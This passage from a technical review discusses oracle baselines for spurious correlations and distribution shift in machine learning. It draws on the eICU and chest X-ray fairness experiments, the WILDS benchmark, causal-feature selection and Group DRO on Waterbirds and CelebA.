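OracleID would lose much more than this small local value if it were used in a region where men are at higher risk. By the same calculation, its AUROC in Midwest would be about 0.62 with gender shown, or 0.66 with the recalculated share of men, compared with 0.87 for the attribute-blind model. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test. A design like that of *MIMM-X* (2025) would measure the loss directly. In one experiment, *MIMM-X* trains on X-rays in which sex predicts pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), then tests on data with the same correlation, no correlation and the opposite correlation.

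OracleMerged, the pooled oracle, again scores below the attribute-blind reference. About 23% of the men and 13% of the women in the pooled data died, so the oracle learns that men are at higher risk, which is wrong for South. The calculation gives an AUROC of 0.84 when the oracle is given gender, and the reported score is 0.826.

None of the domain generalisation methods came close to closing the gap. With gender hidden, the best method, IGA, scored 0.782 and ERM scored 0.766. With gender shown, the best method scored 0.657, only 0.005 above ERM. Selecting models on Missing, where men and women have the same death rate, raised ERM to 0.778 with gender hidden and 0.689 with gender shown, a much smaller gain than in the corrupted-label experiment.

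Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method improved both fairness and overall performance. VREx came closest, with gender shown and selection on Missing. Its AUROC was 0.718 and its TPR gap was 0.399, compared with 0.689 and 0.526 for ERM. Five repetitions are too few to tell whether the improvement is real, since VREx's TPR gap had a standard deviation of 0.133.

### Chest X-rays: an oracle with no gender difference to exploit

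In the chest X-ray experiment, the models predict pneumonia and are tested on PadChest. Men and women in PadChest have the same rate of pneumonia, so a rule based on gender alone scores 0.50. The same rule would score about 0.78 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.65 in CheXpert.

The table shows the results in PadChest with models selected on the training datasets. The last two columns are for models with gender hidden.

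| Model | AUROC, unmodified data | AUROC, gender hidden | AUROC, gender shown | TPR gap | Correlation with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OracleID | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| OracleMerged | 0.812 | 0.811 | 0.817 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| ERM | 0.718 | 0.640 | 0.669 | 0.310 | 0.246 |

OracleID treats men and women almost alike, and its score hardly changes when gender is added as an input. ERM flags men with pneumonia far more often than women with pneumonia. The true labels here are not correlated with gender, so any correlation between predictions and gender is a model error.

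Zhang and colleagues state that giving the network the patient's gender worsened both fairness and overall performance, but on the X-rays the reported averages support only the claim about fairness. ERM's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.669, a difference small enough to be chance. The network could probably infer gender from the image anyway, so the extra input added little information.

The oracle gap with gender hidden is 0.200, but 0.123 of it already existed on the unmodified data, and the other 0.077 appeared after subsampling. OracleID's score stayed the same, which is unsurprising because 4.9% of PadChest images already showed pneumonia, close to the 5% target. The increase therefore comes from changes to ERM's training data, which include the new correlation with gender and the loss of over 40% of the training images, so gender accounts for at most 0.077 of the gap.

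OracleID's results therefore mean different things in the two datasets. In South, OracleID is rewarded in training for using gender, and it would lose much of its performance where the relationship is reversed. In PadChest, it gains nothing from gender, and most of its advantage over ERM comes from other differences between PadChest and the American datasets. On the unmodified eICU data, OracleID scored below ERM.

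OracleID could have gained its advantage in PadChest by learning features of the Spanish hospital's equipment or procedures that happen to accompany pneumonia, rather than signs of the disease itself. The gap between OracleID and ERM also varies by diagnosis. When networks predicted eight diagnoses at once on the unmodified data, OracleID had an average AUROC of 0.894 and ERM had 0.862.

Kina and Petersen show how much a network's performance on X-rays can depend on a non-demographic shortcut. Doctors insert chest drains to treat pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so a drain in the image is evidence of the diagnosis but not a sign of the disease itself. In their training data from CheXpert, drains appeared in 75% of the images with pneumothorax and 25% of those without it. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.995 on test images where drains always accompanied pneumothorax, and 0.226 where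 the relationship was reversed.

After its predictions were recalibrated to a common rate, the network scored 0.73 on both sets, so it had learned some signs of the disease as well as the drain. The shortcut raised AUROC by about 0.27 on the first set, and all of that gain would count towards an oracle's advantage at a hospital with the same pattern. These figures are imprecise because the whole CheXpert test set had only 100 images.

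### What it costs to remove a spurious feature

Removing a feature such as gender because it reduces performance elsewhere can reduce accuracy even when the feature adds no information, as Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. Their theory covers noiseless linear regression with fewer training examples than features.

In their simplest example, the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so it gives no information about the effect of $z_2$. Many weightings fit this example perfectly, and the fitting procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without $s$, the model predicts $2z_1$. With $s$, it gives a weight of 1 to both $z_1$ and $s$, so it predicts $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. This is closer to the truth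 whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, even though $s$ adds no information beyond $z_1$ and $z_2$.

Khani and Liang found the same trade-off when they trained neural networks to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature.

| Test photographs | Accuracy with the earring feature (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.5 | 82.5 |
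| Lipstick and earrings | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Earrings only | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| All, with the worst value of the earring feature | 66.7 | 82.5 |

Removing the feature lowered average accuracy by one point and shifted errors from one group to another. The last row shows accuracy when each photograph is paired with whichever value of the feature harms the prediction most. The model without the feature does much better on this test, and Khani and Liang prove that in the linear setting its error on the test is always lower.

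These networks are comparable to OracleID because the attribute's relationship with the label did not change at test time, but the attribute helps them for a different reason. In Khani and Liang's theory, it helps because there is too little data to learn the other features properly, and in their experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the benefit shrank as the training set grew. In the subsampled South data, gender carries information about death that the clinical measurements do not, so it would still help somewhat on that data even with unlimited training examples.

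Khani and Liang prove that using a spurious feature can change the error even when the feature is independent of the label in both training and test data. Equal rates in PadChest therefore do not by themselves make gender irrelevant. The evidence that OracleID makes little use of gender there is its small gaps.

The other assumption, that removing the attribute gives a fixed ceiling, may not hold, because an attribute-blind oracle's score can depend on how researchers trained it as well as on what they removed. Khani and Liang used the model with the earring feature to label 50,000 unlabelled photographs, then trained a model without the feature on both those labels and the original ones. Its accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 82.5% for the ordinary model without the feature.

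### Fairness at a new hospital

Zhang and colleagues induced their correlations by subsampling. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead studied the demographic differences already present in medical images. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other chest X-ray datasets, including PadChest. To measure how much demographic information a model had encoded, they froze its internal features and trained a classifier to predict the patient's age, race or sex from them.

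Models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. On MIMIC-CXR itself, methods that target demographic shortcuts could close these gaps with little loss of AUROC. For example, models trained in the ordinary way missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and an adversarial method closed this gap at a similar AUROC. These methods used demographic labels, unlike those in the eICU experiment, which used regions as their groups.

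The improvement often failed to transfer to external data. Yang and colleagues compared each model's fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR with its gap on the external data for 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute. In five combinations the correlation was negative, so models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on the external data.

The study also used an "oracle" that selected the existing model with the smallest fairness gap on the external data, rather than training a new one. Across 42 test settings, choosing the model whose features revealed the least about demographics came closer to this oracle than choosing the model that was fairest on MIMIC-CXR.

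This finding seems to conflict with Parikh and colleagues' argument that some encoding is necessary when disease rates differ between groups. Distinguishing between two kinds of invariance can reconcile them. If a model's features are independent of gender altogether, the model must flag men and women equally often, which is wrong in both Midwest and South. If the features are instead independent of gender among patients with the same outcome, the model must have the same true-positive and true-negative rates for men and women.

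Parikh and colleagues prove that only the second kind of invariance is guaranteed to hold when the groups' disease rates change, provided that patients with a given gender and outcome still look the same. Subsampling satisfies this condition by construction. A model with no TPR or TNR gap in Midwest would therefore have none in South, but a model that flagged both genders equally often in Midwest generally would not in South. In one of their tabular experiments, the first kind of invariance reduced AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71, while the second reduced it only to 0.89.

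Removing only some of the demographic information can still help. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased the demographic information that a linear classifier could recover from chest X-ray features, which reduced age-related differences in underdiagnosis. They tested only on held-out patients from CheXpert, the dataset they had trained on, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would transfer to other datasets. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods failed to remove all the demographic information.

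Removing every influence of gender would also be a mistake when gender affects the disease. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, and say that a model's reliance on a demographic attribute should then match the attribute's true causal effect. An oracle trained at one hospital cannot establish that effect, because it learns real biological differences and quirks of local sampling in the same way.

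## Real distribution shifts: in-distribution baselines in WILDS

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added the misleading attribute themselves, so they could also remove it to build an attribute-blind reference. In real data, the spurious attributes are not all known. Tissue slides from a new hospital, for example, may differ in stain, scanner and patients, and a researcher who removed one misleading cue could not know whether others remained. *WILDS*, whose ten datasets contain shifts that arise in practice, instead compares an ERM model's score in new environments with an "in-distribution" score, which usually comes from training and testing in the same environments. Some of the reference models are test-trained or pooled oracles under another name, but others never use data from the test environment.

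### Five in-distribution settings

Researchers often measure a performance drop by testing one model on held-out data from its training environments and on data from a new one, but the two test sets may not be equally hard. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to tell apart where the plants grow densely, so a detector could score lower in a new region even if it had trained there. *WILDS* therefore preferred to keep the test data fixed and change the training data, but few of its datasets had enough labelled examples from the test environments to do this.

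| Setting | Training data | Test data | Datasets | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test environments | Test environments | None of the ten | Too few training examples |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test environments | Test environments | Wheat, cell images, land use, poverty | One model must fit both |
| Train-to-train | Training environments | Training environments | Camera traps, tumours, code | Test sets may differ in difficulty |
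| Average | Training environments | All groups, averaged | Online comments, product reviews | Groups may differ in difficulty |
| Random split | All environments, shuffled | All environments, shuffled | Molecules | Test set changes |

The test-to-test reference is the same kind of model as OracleID in the clinical benchmark. For a fair comparison, it needs as many training examples as the ordinary model. Sample size can also change the accuracy of an attribute-blind reference. In a Colored MNIST experiment in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, the grayscale oracle's accuracy rose from 82% with 500 training images to 93% with 2,000, while the gap between ERM and the oracle fell from 13 points to 3.

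In the mixed-to-test setting, WILDS replaces some of the training examples with examples from the test environments, keeping the total about the same. This controls for both sample size and test difficulty. The score may still be too low, because the model also has to fit the original training environments and sees relatively few examples from the test environments.

The train-to-train setting needs no data from the test environments, because its reference is an ordinary model tested on held-out data from the training environments. The comparison is reasonable when the environments are interchangeable. For example, WILDS splits thousands of code repositories at random between training and test, so neither set should be harder. In other cases, the comparison doesn't control for differences in difficulty. The "average" setting, which compares a model's average score over all groups with its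 score on the worst groups, has the same weakness. The random-split setting doesn't control for difficulty either, because it tests the model on a different mixture of environments from the official test set.

The team chose each model's settings on validation data from a separate environment and reused them for the references, which makes the reported gaps slightly too small. Another bias, which is harder to measure, can make the gaps too large. All five references are tested on at least some of the environments they were trained on, so they can benefit from cues peculiar to those environments.

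### Wheat fields, tumour slides and cell images

Several of the datasets have both a train-to-train and a mixed-to-test comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of them. The second number in each pair is the ERM model's accuracy in the new environments.

| Dataset | Train-to-train | Gap | Mixed-to-test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads | 77.1 and 51.2 | 25.9 | 63.3 and 49.6 | 13.7 |
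| Tumour slides | 93.2 and 70.3 | 22.9 | 82.9 and 71.0 | 11.9 |
| Cell images | 35.9 and 29.9 | 6.0 | 39.8 and 29.9 | 9.9 |

On the wheat dataset, the team could train on the target environments. The task is to draw a box around every wheat head in an overhead photograph. The ordinary model trained on 18 photography sessions in Europe, and the test sessions were in North America and Australia. For the mixed-to-test reference, the team randomly halved each test session, used one half to replace training images, and tested both models on the other half, which had 720 images. The drop from European to overseas images then splits into two parts:

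$$77.1 - 49.6 = \underbrace{(77.1 - 63.3)}_{13.8} + \underbrace{(63.3 - 49.6)}_{13.7}.$$

Training on images from the test sessions removes only the second part of the drop. The first part probably comes mostly from harder photographs, though the mixed model's divided task and small number of overseas images may also contribute. Someone using only the train-to-train comparison would have attributed the whole drop to the shift.

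The sessions differ greatly, as these four examples show.

| Session | ERM trained in Europe (%) | Mixed-to-test reference (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usask 1, Canada | 77.1 | 78.3 | 1.2 |
| CIMMYT 1, Mexico | 48.0 | 63.1 | 15.1 |
| KSU 3, United States | 48.9 | 73.3 | 24.4 |
| Terraref 2, United States | 16.0 | 34.7 | 18.7 |

The European model does about equally badly on CIMMYT 1 and KSU 3, but it has much more room to improve on KSU 3. The model's worst score is on Terraref 2, where the reference also does badly because the photographs have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the heads.

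In the tumour task, a model decides whether a small patch of lymph node contains tumour. The team chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinct. That hospital supplied only ten slides, too few for a full target-trained reference, so the team moved one slide, with about 6% of the test patches, into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so at least part of the drop in accuracy at the test hospital is due to the shift.

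The team thinks 82.9% is probably an underestimate of what training on the test hospital's data could achieve. The increase is about three standard errors across the ten training runs, but all ten used the same randomly chosen slide, so they don't show how much the result depends on that choice. It is also unclear how much of the gap to 93.2% a model could close with more slides from the test hospital, and how much is due to harder patches.

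Knowing the likely cause can partly make up for the missing reference. Earlier work had identified staining as the main difference between hospitals, and randomly varying the stain colours during training could close the gap on a variant of this dataset. This resembles an attribute-blind oracle, except that it addresses only the cue that the researchers suspected.

On the cell images, the train-to-train comparison understated the effect of the shift. It gave a gap of 6.0 points, compared with 9.9 when both models were tested on images from the test environments.

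### When training on the target does not help

*WILDS* also uses target-trained references to decide which datasets to leave out. One excluded dataset records pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. A logistic regression uses what the officer could observe beforehand to predict whether the person had a weapon. *WILDS* sets the threshold so that the model finds 60% of all weapons in the test data, then measures precision, the share of flagged people who were armed.

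| Training data | Precision, Black pedestrians | Precision, white pedestrians | Precision, Bronx | Precision, Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians, 155,929 stops | 0.135 | 0.362 | – | – |
| Black pedestrians only, 155,929 stops | 0.131 | 0.360 | – | – |
| All boroughs, 69,129 stops | – | – | 0.075 | 0.224 |
| Bronx only, 69,129 stops | – | – | 0.074 | 0.207 |

(The sizes follow the team's description of the experiment; the captions of its results swap them.)

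Training only on the worst-served group or borough did not change precision for that group or borough, so a lack of relevant training data is an unlikely cause of the disparity. The evidence is stronger for the Bronx, which supplied only 29% of the full training data. Black pedestrians made up 64%, so the model trained on everyone was already trained mostly on the same kind of stop as the model trained only on Black pedestrians.

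The team concludes that the data are noisier for some groups and places, possibly because of biased policing. A short calculation supports this. If $\pi$ is the share of stopped people in a group who are armed, then

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Research cited by the team found that Black people stopped on this suspicion were one-fifth as likely as white people to have a weapon. If the true-positive and false-positive rates were equal across the two groups, the odds on the left would differ by a factor of at least five. The odds for the reported precisions differ by a factor of 3.6. Police stops of people who were rarely armed could therefore account for the whole disparity, and retraining a model on those stops cannot change how often they were justified.

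The other example concerns proteins that bind to DNA and switch genes on or off. These proteins bind at different places in different cell types even though the DNA sequence is the same, so the models also received a measurement of how accessible each stretch of DNA was in the given cell type. The team tested two proteins, MAX and JUND, using each cell type in turn as the test environment. The scores are average precision, which is high when the sites a model ranks highest are really bound.

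| Protein | Train and test on one cell type | Train and test on several | Test on a new cell type |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 65.4 | 64.9 | 59.6 |
| JUND | 62.4 | 54.1 | 42.9 |

For JUND, the gap between the first and last columns is 19.5 points, and 8.3 of those are already lost on the training cell types, where MAX loses almost nothing. A single model could not fit all the training cell types as well as separate models did. This can happen when the same input has different correct answers in different cell types and doesn't show which type it came from. The network may also have been too small. In either case, the team thinks a training method designed to be robust to shifts is unlikely to help much. Part of the 8.3 points may also come from the metric, since the middle column ranks sites from several cell types together.

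The separate models also show how much the cell types differ in difficulty. JUND models scored 27.2 on the cell type MCF-7 and 30.5 on HepG2 without training on them. Training on the cell type itself raised the scores to 31.1 and 72.1. The distribution shift therefore explained much of the low score on HepG2 but little of the one on MCF-7, so a better method could gain much only on HepG2. The team left the dataset out of the benchmark because of these differences and unstable training.

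### Local knowledge and local shortcuts

Even when a target-trained reference scores well, the score doesn't show whether the model learned a pattern that holds elsewhere. Suppose that tumour patches at one hospital are usually darker than healthy ones. Tumour tissue may take up more dye, which would hold wherever doctors use that dye. Or the hospital may have happened to stain most of its cancer slides in one dark batch. If the images and labels have the same joint distribution in both cases, every model has the same expected score in both. More data from that distribution would not help to tell the cases apart, because they differ in what would happen with another batch or at another hospital.

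This problem is especially clear in the cell-image reference. Each experiment treats cells in hundreds of small wells, and a camera photographs every well at two sites. For the mixed-to-test comparison, the team moved one of the two photographs into the training data. The reference could use it to learn how cells in this experiment generally look, which is useful, but it could also learn to recognise individual wells by quirks unrelated to the genetic treatment it is supposed to identify. Both would raise its score on the second photograph.

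A stricter split could separate these explanations. Thirty control treatments appear on each of an experiment's four plates, so a researcher could train on three plates and test on the fourth. The model could then still benefit from knowing the experiment's general appearance, but not from recognising a well. With hospital data, a researcher could similarly hold out whole staining batches, or train on earlier patients and test on later ones.

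Testing the target-trained model at other sites is also informative, but a drop in performance there would be ambiguous, because a model that has adapted to one hospital's dye may do badly elsewhere without having learned anything false about its own patients. Changing the suspected cue while keeping the rest of the environment the same is more informative. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports such results for text classification with a cue about an actor.

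| Test examples | ERM accuracy (%) | IRM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue absent | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |

If the three sets were equally large, ERM would have the higher overall accuracy, 73.4% against 70.4%, but the breakdown shows that ERM depends on the cue much more than IRM does. The same test would work on a target-trained oracle, but only if someone already suspects the right cue.

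When nobody knows of a spurious cue, a search may find one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, use a gradient-based method called OODSelect to look for subsets of the out-of-distribution test data where models that do better in distribution don't do better. They found subsets whose examples share a recognisable meaning. Such a subset suggests a cue to investigate, but it could also stand out because its labels are wrong, so the cue still needs a direct test.

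### Whether the benchmarks test for spurious correlations at all

On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the test environment, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a method avoids spurious correlations. If the shift to the test environment lowered the accuracy of models that rely on a spurious attribute, they say, the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation. They find such a correlation in most of the leading benchmarks they examined.

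Colored MNIST can illustrate the argument. A fixed model's accuracy at flip probability $p$ can be written as $s + (0.5 - p)d$, where $s$ is its accuracy with random colours and $d$ measures its reliance on colour. Suppose that $s$ and $d$ vary independently across a collection of models. The covariance between accuracy in training, where the average flip probability is 0.15, and accuracy in the test environment is then

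$$\operatorname{Var}(s) + 0.35\,(0.5 - p)\operatorname{Var}(d).$$

When $p$ is below 0.5, both terms are positive; the second becomes negative only if the correlation between colour and label reverses. Colour may be a weaker cue than in training, but as long as it predicts the label in the same direction, models that use it score higher on the benchmark.

The formula also implies a limit to the diagnosis. With $p = 0.9$, the covariance is $\operatorname{Var}(s) - 0.14\operatorname{Var}(d)$, which is negative only if the standard deviation of $d$ is more than about 2.7 times that of $s$. If the models differ mainly in how well they read digits, accuracy can stay on the line even though the correlation between colour and label has reversed. The pattern is a good reason to suspect a benchmark, but it depends partly on which models the researchers compare.

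The 13.7-point gap on wheat in *WILDS* shows that training on the target helps, but not that the European model relied on a spurious cue, because the model may never have seen some varieties of wheat. On the datasets with new environments, IRM, CORAL and Group DRO generally failed to improve on ERM. On the cell images, IRM scored 8.2% and ERM 29.9%. Either the methods cannot remove harmful cues or the datasets contain few cues that reverse, and the in-distribution baseline is consistent with both explanations.

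The most recent abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when designing new benchmarks. Such an event can break a local correlation that no one has identified. Evaluating a target-trained oracle from before the event on data from after it would then test whether the oracle relied on that correlation, which its original score could not do.

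### Causal features as a substitute

Because each column in tabular data has a meaning, a researcher can try to approximate an attribute-blind model by keeping only the features that cause the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, sorting the features using published research and their own judgement. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causal, high blood pressure as an effect, and obesity as only "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also affect weight.

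In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy in both familiar and new domains, up to error bars. Their accuracy also fell no more between domains than the causal models' accuracy did. In seven tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the most common label. Five tasks had features that were clearly effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains.

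The main exception was the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where some smaller sets of features did better than the full set. Those smaller sets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so the exception doesn't favour causal features.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, where they examined three of the tasks with the largest differences. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while for many of the other features this relation hardly changed. Unmeasured common causes or misclassified features could explain this. The causal models were therefore poor stand-ins for invariant predictors.

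Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which $y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$ plus noise of variance 1, where $x$ is the causal feature and $\mathbf{r}$ contains the others. The models trained with $s = 1$. Using all the features was better when $s$ stayed at 1 in the test data, and using $x$ alone was better when $s$ changed to −1. If the features are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and training data are unlimited, the expected squared errors are

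$$\text{all features: } 1 + (1-s)^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2, \qquad x \text{ alone: } 1 + s^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2.$$

Using all the features is therefore better whenever $s$ is above 0.5, meaning the relationship keeps more than half its strength.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold in ordinary tabular data, and in their own simulations, too, causal features did best only under a strong shift. Machlanski and colleagues object that the study did not check whether features were stable before including them. This is a fair criticism of treating the selected features as invariant, but stability is hard to check in advance. Only eight of the 16 tasks had at least two training domains with enough data, and a feature that is stable across those domains may still change in the next one. Checking stability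 in the test domain would require labels from that domain, which a target-trained oracle receives.

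## Group labels: an oracle told which attribute to ignore

A group-label oracle needs no data from the test environment. It uses labels for the spurious attribute in the training data to rely on that attribute less, whereas an oracle trained on the test environment learns to use the attribute.

The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The model has to classify the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Each combination of label (bird type) and attribute (background) is a group, so there are four groups. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) reports the number of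 images in each.

| Group | Training images | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2 |

In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

### The Group DRO objective

A model that misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land could still have a training accuracy of 98.8%, so ERM has little reason to learn them. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the largest group loss instead of the average:

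$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\hat P_g$ is the set of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, and then an example from it.
2. Compute the loss on that example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
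3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Change the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

If $\eta_q$ is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other group's grows by a factor of about 2.7 over 100 updates of each group. An earlier algorithm switched to the group with the highest loss at every iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable.

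The group label affects only the weights. It is never an input to the network, so the finished model doesn't need it at test time.

A good worst-group accuracy carries over to other environments in a way that a test-trained oracle's score does not. If a new environment contains the same groups in proportions $q_g$, and the model's accuracy on group $g$ is $A_g$, then

$$\sum_g q_g A_g \;\ge\; \min_g A_g.$$

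On Colored MNIST, this covers every possible flip probability.

Training with group labels lowers accuracy where the spurious correlation still holds. For an environment with the same group proportions as the Waterbirds training set, the ERM model is a test-trained oracle. With the best settings Sagawa and colleagues found, ERM had 97.0% accuracy there and Group DRO had 93.5%, so average accuracy alone would rank the group-label oracle below ERM. On the worst group, Group DRO had 91.4% accuracy and ERM had 63.7%.

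### Overfitting in small groups

With unlimited data and perfect training, Group DRO would by definition have the lowest worst-group loss of any model in its class. With real networks and limited data, the objective alone guarantees little. Sagawa and colleagues show this on two datasets. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the spurious attribute is gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

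| Training (worst-group test accuracy, %) | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, until converged | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| A single pass over the data | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Best settings from a search | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 |

With standard settings, the group labels made no difference on CelebA. Both networks fitted practically every training image, including the blond men, so the loss was close to zero in every group. Minimising the average loss therefore also minimised the largest group loss. The networks fail on the rare group only when the images are new, because they have memorised its training examples instead of learning what its members have in common.

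A strong penalty on large weights, or a very short training run, prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly. ERM and Group DRO distribute the remaining errors differently. ERM concentrates them in the rare group, so the same regularisation that makes Group DRO effective makes ERM worse on that group.

Even with the penalty, training accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 2$, this term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the smaller group even when the two groups' losses are equal. The change raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

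The same labels can thus produce an "oracle" with 41% or 89% accuracy on CelebA. Accuracy also depends on the method that uses the labels. Sampling every group equally often, a simpler method, reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. It did worse than ERM on MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. Equal sampling scored 64.8% there, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for Group DRO.

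### Inferred groups

Annotating an attribute by hand is expensive, so many methods infer the groups instead and treat annotated groups as the standard to reach. Han and Zou motivate their method by pointing to a large gap in worst-group accuracy between models trained with inferred groups and models trained with "oracle" group labels. They argue that more accurate inference would narrow this gap.

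One of Han and Zou's datasets is CivilComments, a set of online comments from *WILDS*. The label is whether a comment is toxic, and the attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities. In *WILDS*, worst-group accuracy was 56.0% for ERM and 70.0% for Group DRO. Han and Zou report the same figure for Group DRO and a slightly higher one for ERM.

| Method (worst-group accuracy, %) | Groups | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
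|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 3.4 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 58.6 |
| Group DRO | Annotated | 69.8 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| EIIL | Inferred | 65.5 | 77.2 | 81.7 | 67.0 |
| LISA | Annotated | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |
| GIC with mixing | Inferred | 72.2 | 86.3 | 89.4 | 72.5 |

As Han and Zou describe it, EIIL (Creager et al., 2021) looks for the grouping that maximises Group DRO's loss, then trains Group DRO on that grouping. The gap of 3.0 to 12.7 points between the second and third rows is therefore mostly due to not having annotations.

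Colored MNIST shows why inferring groups can work. If an ordinary model classifies purely by colour, it misclassifies exactly the images whose colour contradicts the label. The grouping that gives one group the highest loss puts all of these images together. Combining this split with the label recovers all four groups without colour annotations. The split also produces environments with flip probabilities of 0 and 1, which differ much more than the 0.1 and 0.2 of the original training environments. Inferred environments could therefore help an invariance method more than the ones the researcher supplied.

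By the same reasoning, inference would fail if label noise were 10% and the colour flip probability were 20%, because the ordinary model would then follow the digit. It would misclassify the images whose digit contradicts the label, and a robust method trained on the resulting split would learn not to rely on the digit.

GIC, Han and Zou's method, relies less on one model's errors. It uses the fact that a spurious attribute's relation to the label changes between datasets. GIC trains a small classifier, with output $\hat a$, to minimise

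$$H(y, \hat a) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat a)\right).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, so $\hat a$ has to predict the label well in the training data. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards $\hat a$ for having a different relationship to the label in the training data than in a comparison dataset. An output based on the bird itself would do well on the first term but gain nothing from the second. The comparison data can be a validation set, a reweighted sample of the training data or unlabelled images from the test set, although using test images breaks the rules of domain generalisation.

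The last row of the table shows results for GIC's inferred groups with LISA's training procedure, which blends pairs of examples that share either the label or the attribute, but not both. Results with inferred groups are within 2.9 points of those with annotated groups on every dataset, and match them on CelebA and CivilComments.

Better group inference explains only part of GIC's improvement over EIIL. Han and Zou found that, with Group DRO as the training method, replacing EIIL's groups with GIC's raised accuracy by 3.0 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA. Keeping GIC's groups but replacing Group DRO with mixing raised it by another 6.1 and 7.3 points. Much of the gap that motivated GIC seems to come from how the training method handles imperfect groups.

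### Scores above the oracle's

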